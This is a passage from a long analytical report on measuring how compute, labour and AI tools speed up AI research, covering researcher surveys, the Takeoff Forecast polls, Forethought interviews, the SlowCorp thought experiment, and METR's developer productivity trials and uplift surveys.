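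Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. This seems to contradict the CSET survey, but respondents to that survey were describing their own projects. A researcher can be short of colleagues even if most of the field's progress comes from cheaper chips.

The question also compares changes of different sizes. Halving the number of researchers is a twofold cut. But if the price of computing fell 20-fold over the decade, halving that fall on a logarithmic scale would make it about 4.5-fold, and the same money would buy less than a quarter as much compute by the end of the decade. Respondents might therefore rank compute first simply because they were imagining a larger cut. Progress in algorithms is also an odd item on the list, because researchers produce it using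 the other inputs.

Individual answers varied widely, and far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. Taken literally, 100% means that with half the input there would have been no AI progress in ten years. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question. They also take the fairly even results across the five inputs as evidence that cheap computing is not the main driver of progress. They may be right, but the results would also be fairly even if people answered "somewhat less" whatever the input, much as the energy experts may have answered "about 20%" whatever the budget.

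### Ten times the compute, or a tenth

Forecasters often use a compute exponent of about 0.43, which comes from two informal polls used in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). That paper was written for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. The polls asked researchers how much faster their work would go with ten times the compute and how much slower with a tenth of it. One poll, on Twitter, had 185 respondents, and the other, on Slack, had six, all AI safety researchers.

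| Change in compute | Who answered | Median speed | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 185 people on Twitter | 1.2x–2x, toward the high end | 0.08–0.30 |
| 10x | 6 safety researchers | 1.18x | 0.07 |
| One tenth | The same 6 | 0.6x | 0.22 |
| One tenth | Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure | 0.4x | 0.40 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6x figure to 0.4x because the safety researchers' work seemed to need less compute than research at the leading companies. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22% of the present speed. If staff worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each hour of their work would have a thirtieth of the compute, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. This implies an exponent of 0.43, since 30^(1 − 0.43) is about 7.

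Every exponent that comes directly from the poll answers is below 0.43, so that figure depends more on the adjustment than on the polls. The CSET survey supports the direction of the adjustment, because heavy users of compute worry more about losing it, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

The six safety researchers' answers also don't fit a Cobb-Douglas function, which would give the same exponent for an increase as for a cut. Fitting their two medians to the more general formula gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, which implies that even unlimited compute would raise output by only about 26%. Gelles and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up AI progress by at least 50%. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and they may have planned their work around the compute they had. If so, losing most of it would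 disrupt their plans, but they would have no plans ready for using ten times as much.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25x. These people have seen both excellent and ordinary colleagues at work, but none has seen a company staffed only by excellent ones.

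### Nine hundred times the labour

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports conversations held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee worked at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips.

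The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. They then estimated how long the company would need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods. Their answers imply these speed-ups:

| Researcher | Own past project | 3–5 years of progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2–2.5x | 3x |
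| 2 | 2–10x | 3.3x | – | – |
| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps far more | – | – | 20x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2.5–3.3x | – |
| 5 | – | 3x | 5–10x | – |

Forethought summarises the range as 2x to 20x. Two of the researchers expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, and another expected it to shrink. If output depended on labour through a fixed exponent, 2x would imply an exponent of 0.10 and 20x would imply 0.44.

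Individual answers were also inconsistent. The interviewers asked how much time the company would save if, for example, no experiment had bugs or teams shared resources better. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these separate gains together and got about 14x on average, compared with about 5x when the same people estimated the overall speed-up directly. As with the office tasks and software projects, breaking the question into parts raised the estimate, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

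The interviews are more useful for what the researchers said about their work. Most said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Others said that people usually find bugs in small trial runs, so bugs waste little time in large ones, and that the main delay in small experiments is writing the code. The researchers had seen these things themselves, but none had seen anything like 900 times the labour. Forethought also warns that it found all five through its own professional networks and that they probably represent people who expect fast progress.

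### A laboratory with one week to work

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, tries to make such questions easier by also describing a company with vastly less labour than today's, since people find it hard to imagine one with vastly more. All three of its imaginary companies have the same total compute, 10 million chip-years on Nvidia's H100.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
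|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that expanded fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems that work 50 times as fast as people have taken over its research. The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is 20 times.

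The argument is a good test of consistency. Someone who thinks that automation would only double the rate of progress has to explain why SlowCorp would not manage half as much as NormalCorp. One possible explanation is that labour and compute are complements. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, 50 times the labour makes output about 2 times as large, while a fiftieth of the labour makes it about 25 times smaller. The author compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but extra water hardly helps.

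The author doubts that the scarcer of staff and compute sets a hard limit on AI research. The compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so if there were such a limit, it would be a strange coincidence for staff and compute to be in balance today. Commenters on the essay replied that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models have grown too, so that number may have changed little. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers experimenting only on small models might never have discovered its value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods weaken the case for runaway progress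 on fixed compute, but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

A more basic objection is that today's laboratories are organised around their present mix of people and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and only a week to finish everything, less time than a large training run normally takes. A present-day company would do badly under those conditions, but one that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated much of the work of choosing and tuning experiments, and designed its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, though nobody knows by how much. People who imagine today's staff working at SlowCorp will therefore exaggerate how much it loses, and that exaggeration carries over to the argument's conclusion about AutomatedCorp.

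The objection applies to survey questions too. A researcher who imagines losing 90% of their compute tomorrow will predict a larger loss than one who imagines a field that never had that compute.

### What the companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from records instead of opinions. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. If each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants, then

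ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Companies will then use ten times as much compute per employee if σ is 1, and the same amount as before if σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This implies that companies would use about 380 times as much compute per employee, and that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

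They then ran a second version that replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but the models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would mean that staff and large experiments can hardly replace each other. With the same data, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips looks possible if the input is compute, but very unlikely if it is the number of large experiments.

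The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Their headcounts also included sales and office staff, and many wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites.

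Even with better data, this method would not independently check what researchers say. It infers σ from what companies bought, assuming that managers know how much staff and compute contribute to research. If managers overrate compute, their budgets will contain the same mistake as their survey answers. An independent check has to compare what companies bought with the research they produced.

### Shortages and windfalls

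The obvious way to make that comparison is to find teams that suddenly lost or gained compute while similar teams did not. Researchers have studied laboratories hit by fires and floods this way, but nobody seems to have published such a study of AI teams and compute.

AI companies have had enormous increases in compute, but their effect on research is hard to isolate. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its annual rate of spending rose about 90-fold, although this includes training and serving models as well as experiments. Over the same period Anthropic also hired staff, improved its algorithms and gave its researchers far better AI tools, any of which could explain faster progress.

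Analysts disagree about how much of the acceleration in Anthropic's research came from AI and how much from added compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. In response, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute to match, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. One model he uses, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its compute, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the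 evidence that METR found most informative.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. This fits what researchers expected in the CSET survey, where 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had driven the past decade's progress and 53% strongly agreed that they would drive the next decade's.

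Kaplan's figure covers the training of finished models. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute of their own, so the figure doesn't show that compute matters little for research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figure does weaken estimates like Whitfill and Wu's, which derive research compute from outsiders' figures for training compute.

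Companies could improve estimates of σ by publishing more data on their compute and research spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a company allocates its compute and gives a first snapshot. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask companies to report the share of research spending that goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI models. To measure the effect of compute directly, companies would still have to vary it between similar teams.

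### Small changes and hundredfold ones

Researchers' answers are most trustworthy for conditions close to their own. They have seen teams get somewhat more or less compute, and a modest change leaves most of a laboratory's projects and habits in place, so they don't have to imagine a reorganised company.

There is a mathematical reason as well. Forecasters don't know the right production function, but this matters little for small changes. Suppose that, at today's level, 1% more compute raises output by 0.43%. With the same staff, output would then change as follows:

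| Compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2x | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 10x | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 100x | 1.7 | 7.2 | 23.7 |

All three functions agree about 20% more compute, and they differ 14-fold about a hundred times as much.

Very small changes are not ideal either, because their effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose the true exponent is 0.43 and a researcher's estimate of output is off by five percentage points. If the question is about 20% more compute, the estimate implies an exponent of about 0.16 or 0.67, depending on the direction of the error. If the question is about twice as much compute, the implied exponent is about 0.38 or 0.49. Asking about doubling or halving is therefore a reasonable compromise.

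What counts as a small change in compute also shifts quickly. At Anthropic's rate of growth, compute spending rises tenfold in about 20 months, so a researcher who predicted in early 2024 what their team would do with ten times the compute has probably since seen what a team with that much can do. Companies that recorded such predictions could compare them with what happened, if they allowed for everything else that changed.

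## Can developers tell how much AI tools speed up their own work?

The effect of AI tools is easier to test than the effect of more compute. In a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025, software developers estimated that AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the tools had added 19%. The 19% applies only to the tools of early 2025, and developers now have far more capable ones. The trial is still useful as a test of whether people can tell how much a tool speeds them up.

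### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

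The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded how long each took. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × ln(forecast time without AI) + error

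where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. For two tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it. It came to 1.19.

At the end, the developers gave a single figure for how AI had affected their speed across all their tasks, where 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant twice as slow and 1 meant no difference. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for closer predictions. The last column of the table gives the speed uplift, which is the time the same tasks would have taken without AI divided by the time they took with it.

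| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | −24% | 1.3x |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Economists | −39% | 1.6x |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.6x |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 0.84x |

The experts were further off than the developers, so the error did not come only from people judging their own work. Observers in the computer tutorial study were too pessimistic about other people's work, but the experts here were too optimistic, possibly because they relied on earlier trials. Becker and colleagues list several trials in which AI made developers 21% to 65% faster, but these used short, artificial exercises, so the experts may have taken the outside view with the wrong reference class.

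Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and their forecasts went wrong in the way one would expect with an unfamiliar tool. The errors in their forecasts with and without AI did not cancel out. If the tasks without AI had taken exactly as long as forecast, the tasks with AI would have taken 57% longer than forecast (1.19/0.76).

The forecasts were still useful for comparing tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. AI slowed developers less on the tasks where they expected it to save more time, and not at all on the one-third of tasks where they expected it to save the most. Unlike the Nigerian business owners, who could not tell which groups would gain most from the money, these developers had some idea of which tasks suited AI, though they were wrong about how much time it would save.

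### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers recorded their times accurately. Becker and colleagues checked those times against the length of the screen recordings and found nearly the same slowdown (24% and 25% on the tasks they could compare). The developers' mistake was in judging how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

The developers could learn little from their own experience because each finished about 15 tasks of very different lengths, and a 19% difference is hard to notice among so few. A participant who discussed the result in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* later got a personal estimate from METR, which ranged from AI tripling the time taken to AI cutting it by 40%. If a statistical analysis could not show whether AI had helped, this developer probably could not tell from memory either.

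People without usable feedback tend to keep their prior belief. After about 30 hours of work each, roughly half of it with AI, the developers' average estimate of the speedup from AI had fallen only from 24% to 20%. The trainees in the US job programme made a similar mistake when they assumed that an expensive course must have worked.

Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer could easily notice that they were typing less and overlook a few minutes of waiting here and there.

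Developers may therefore have mistaken ease for speed, but one survey gives some reason to doubt this. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied with the tool, about 60% reported saving less than an hour, and the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34. If people simply confused liking a tool with being faster, the two answers should be more strongly correlated.

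The misjudgement may have caused part of the slowdown. The developers could always choose not to use AI, so anyone who knew it was slowing them down would have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues think optimism led developers to use it too much. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one of them spent at least an hour on a task with AI before undoing everything and starting again without it.

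### How much the trial can show

Sixteen developers are a small sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data, assuming that effects vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It estimates a 66–79% probability that AI slowed developers down on average, and finds that a repeat of the trial could show developers taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. The trial is therefore weak evidence that early-2025 AI slowed developers in general.

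The sample size matters less for the finding that these particular developers were wrong, because they reported a time saving of 20% and even the favourable end of METR's interval is a slowdown of 2%. Another group might have misjudged by a different amount or in the other direction.

Critics also argued that the developers had too little practice with the tools, which take a lot of practice to use well according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective*. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours took about 25% less time on tasks with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brought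 the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero.

Quentin Anthony, the one experienced user in the original analysis, took 38% less time on tasks with AI. He was one of four developers who were faster with it, according to *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (The Decoder, 2025). Anthony thinks the others were slower because people treat language models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool, not because they lacked skill. His was the best result of 16 developers with about 15 tasks each, so it probably includes some luck, but a gain this large shows that the average did not apply to everyone.

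Another objection, made in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, is that the setting was unusually bad for AI, which helps most with unfamiliar work. The trial's data support this. AI slowed developers more on tasks they rated themselves expert at, and several said it lacked unwritten knowledge about their project. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects, which include a lot of research code. But the objection explains the slowdown better than it explains the wrong estimates, because the developers knew how familiar they were with their code and still expected AI to save them time.

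Developers might also have done more on each task with AI, which would make the extra time partly worthwhile. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had it, though this could be due to chance. But those who said AI led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, so the extra work is unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown. It also wouldn't justify developers' answers, because the question was about time.

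### Stated and measured gains in other studies

Developers can also underestimate the gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, in which freelance developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, but on average they estimated their gain at about 35%. The paper attributes the difference between the trials to task complexity, since AI does well on small, self-contained tasks.

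That explains why the measured effects differed, but not why the estimates were so alike. AI increased the time taken by 19% in one trial and reduced it by 56% in the other, yet people who had used the tools estimated gains of 20% and 35%. If people tend to answer "somewhat faster" whatever the tool, they will overestimate a tool that does little and underestimate one that does a lot. Two trials are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that users of today's much better tools overestimate their gains as METR's developers did.

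Reviews find that stated gains are usually larger than measured ones. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023 and found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested measures. They could not calculate an average gap because the studies used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, typically about five per study. In another review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), the highest gains come from users and vendors and are about 70 percentage points above the lowest, which come from independent measurements.

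*Vibe Coding* also compares METR's trial with a study that Anthropic ran on its own staff, who reported a 50% gain. It attributes the difference to method alone, since the AI models were of a similar generation. But Anthropic's staff worked in a different organisation on different code, and they may really have gained more. To measure the gap between stated and true gains, researchers need both figures for the same people, as METR had.

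Records of work inside companies cover many more people than trials do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, which can carry out long tasks partly on their own, the measures changed as follows:

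| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +23% |
| Tasks finished | No significant change; the data rule out a rise of more than 12% |

With more code to review, reviews took longer, and more of the submitted code needed revision. Chen and Stratton also predicted the length of tasks from their descriptions and found no increase. They did not survey anyone, but their data suggest that a developer in one of these firms could truthfully report writing much more code while the firm finished hardly any more work.

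It is hard to tell whether a stated gain is wrong when the question doesn't specify the output. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI had raised their productivity, and activity logs showed that AI users' typing had increased more than non-users'. The survey and the logs agree, but neither shows that the developers finished more. The same doubt applies to surveys that ask for a number. The median respondent in a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR, which ran the survey, is sceptical that the gain was so large.

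### The trial that developers would not join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to follow the effect of AI as the tools improved, and then decided that it could not trust the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The raw estimates were:

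| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that developers took 18% less time with AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that present the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The intervals for both results include no effect, and METR regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

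The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

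Leaving out tasks of this kind makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each. All ten tasks then take 60 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.67x. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the measured uplift is 1x. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

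The true value lies above that bound, by an amount that depends partly on the developers' expectations, because they withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The first trial suggests that such expectations pick out roughly the right tasks but exaggerate the savings, so the withheld tasks would probably have shown larger gains than the others, but perhaps not as large as the developers thought. The change among returning developers, from 19% more time with AI to 18% less, does not measure how much the tools improved, because developers withheld tasks, only 10 of the original 16 came back, and their tasks had changed.

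Measuring time was also harder than in the first trial. A developer who gives a task to an agent may work on something else until it finishes, and some said it was hard to tell how much time to record for each task. Some also said they chose different kinds of work when they had agents, or finished the same task to a different standard, such as with more tests or documentation. In these cases, comparing times misses part of what AI changed, even if developers record their time correctly.

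### When nobody works without AI

The control group in METR's trials was tasks done without AI. As fewer people are willing to do such tasks, researchers lose the measurements they need to check self-estimates, and developers lose the experience on which to base them. Viewers of the organ donation video had to think back only ten minutes, but a developer who has used agents every day for a year has to remember what unaided work was like, and may have changed since. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers' unaided skills might weaken as they used AI more. The measured gain from AI would then grow even if the tools stayed the same.

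It is hard to predict which way this will bias self-estimates. The planning fallacy would lead developers to underestimate how long work takes without AI, which would make AI look less useful. Dislike of working without AI may have the opposite effect. One developer in the second trial compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone who feels this way may well overestimate how long the work would take without AI. METR's first trial can't settle the question, because its developers still did much of their work without AI.

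METR has listed several ways to make trials work again. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to accept limits on their AI use. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would also stop developers from withholding tasks, but it would not stop them from declining to take part.

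METR tried a version of this last approach in November 2026, but without a no-AI group. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is the kind of research task that forecasters care about, and nobody had to give up AI, but the study did not measure total uplift, which requires a comparison with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, and if Opus made them five times as fast, Fable 5 would make them nine times as fast.

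*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that researchers use their judgement to estimate how long a set of tasks would take a person without AI, then measure how long people take with the latest tools. For example, it estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours of unaided work. Testing each new model on 50 tasks that take about an hour with AI would be cheap, at roughly $10,000. Using the same tasks every time would make comparisons between models fair, because an error in the estimated unaided time would affect all of them equally. However, the total uplift would be only as accurate as the 80-hour estimate. If the interpreter would really take 120 hours, a developer who finishes it in eight has an uplift of 15x, not 10x.

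## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

In surveys from the first half of 2026, the typical reported gain from AI tools ranged from 1.4x to 4x. The surveys differed in their questions as well as their respondents, and "AI makes me four times as productive" can be accurate in one sense of "productive" and a large exaggeration in another.

### What "4x" can mean

Estimates of speed uplift, or how many times longer the work would have taken without AI, depend on which tasks people have in mind. METR points out that they may think of the tasks they would have done without AI or the tasks they did with it. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uses "current work acceleration" for the second measure applied to a whole company, meaning how much slower the company would have been if it had done last week's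 work without AI.

Value uplift compares the worth of everything people produced when they had AI to the worth of what they would have produced without it, which may be a different set of tasks.

Greenblatt's other two measures describe what it would take to make up for losing AI. Serial labour acceleration is how much faster all staff would have to work, and parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff there would have to be.

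Different questions about the same week can have different answers. METR gives the example of academics who use AI to make small websites that might otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on such a website, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. In the other 36 hours, they use AI to finish research that would have taken 48 hours without it. The website is worth only as much as six hours of unaided research, so without AI they would have skipped it and spent all 40 hours on research.

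| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on the tasks they did | (48 + 120) / 40 | 4.2x |
| Speed uplift on the tasks they would have done without AI | 40 / 30 | 1.33x |
| Value uplift | (48 + 6) / 40 | 1.35x |
| Serial labour acceleration | Same as value uplift, if twice the speed gives twice the value | 1.35x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 1.35^(1/0.64) to 1.35^(1/0.49) | 1.6x–1.8x |

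The last row uses the exponents from the GitHub projects, which are only a rough guide to research. The researcher can truthfully report working four times as fast in a week when AI raised the value of their work by about a third. If nobody looked at the website, the value uplift would fall to 1.2x, but the speedup would still be 4.2x.

The gap comes from task substitution. When AI makes some tasks easier, people do more of them, including many that weren't worth doing before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, the company's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody had done the work before, so Anthropic presumably thought the fixes were worth less than four years of a person's time, though they may still have been very useful. Counting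 them as four years of output would exaggerate what AI added.

Asking only how much AI speeds up research can also understate its value. If AI lets a researcher do an important analysis that would otherwise have been impossible, there is no sensible estimate of how long it would have taken without AI.

Companies often report the share of code that AI writes, which is even harder to convert into any of these measures. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its main codebase in May 2026. That would make its staff five times as fast only if they had spent all their time writing code and now spent none instructing Claude or checking its work.

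### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to measure speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value, which it intended to produce similar answers in different ways. For value, it asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI.

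The median speed uplift was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected speed to be higher because of task substitution, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. One reason may be that few people had built websites like the one in the example. METR also thinks that people often think in terms of speed, so some may have answered the value questions with speed in mind.

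The months and fraction questions should have given equivalent answers. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work would have produced half as much value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably, and rounding may explain part of the difference. People who think in multiples tend to choose 1.5, 2 or 3, while people who think in fractions may choose three-quarters, which corresponds to 1.33x.

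Answers to the copies question should have been larger than answers to the months question, because a team of copies has to coordinate, but METR did not find that they clearly were. Respondents may have overlooked the need to coordinate, as the Lego observers did, or repeated the number they had already given. METR notes that respondents could have guessed it was checking their consistency, so the moderate correlations between the value measures are weak evidence that they thought each question through.

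Some people also struggled with questions about the week they had actually worked. METR scored every response for signs of poor quality, and only about a third had none. The most common fault was giving shares of working time that added up to at least 150%. METR dropped the ten worst of the 359 responses. Most of its main results changed little with stricter or looser filtering, but the median speed uplift was sensitive to it.

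METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers to be more accurate because they knew about its 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated their gains. But it says they may have lowered them too far, or may do work that AI helps less. The other groups may also have been more self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. If people who are excited about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about it, the other groups' medians would be too high.

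METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could inspect, had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, whose descriptions didn't match its sense of what AI agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It could not judge the other two.

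The check shows that the highest answers are unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about the median. The highest answers will include exaggeration, because people who overestimate are more likely to give them. Public work also leaves out anything valuable that someone did inside their organisation.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has published several surveys of its staff, and the productivity gains that staff report have risen steeply. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers said that Claude made them 50% more productive on average, up from 20% a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025).

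Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands, such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time", and the highest band was more than 100%. Someone who was ten times as productive would have ticked the same box as someone who was slightly more than twice as productive. About 14% of respondents chose the highest band. If Anthropic counted each of their gains as 110% but those gains actually averaged 400%, the overall average would have been 91%, not 50%.

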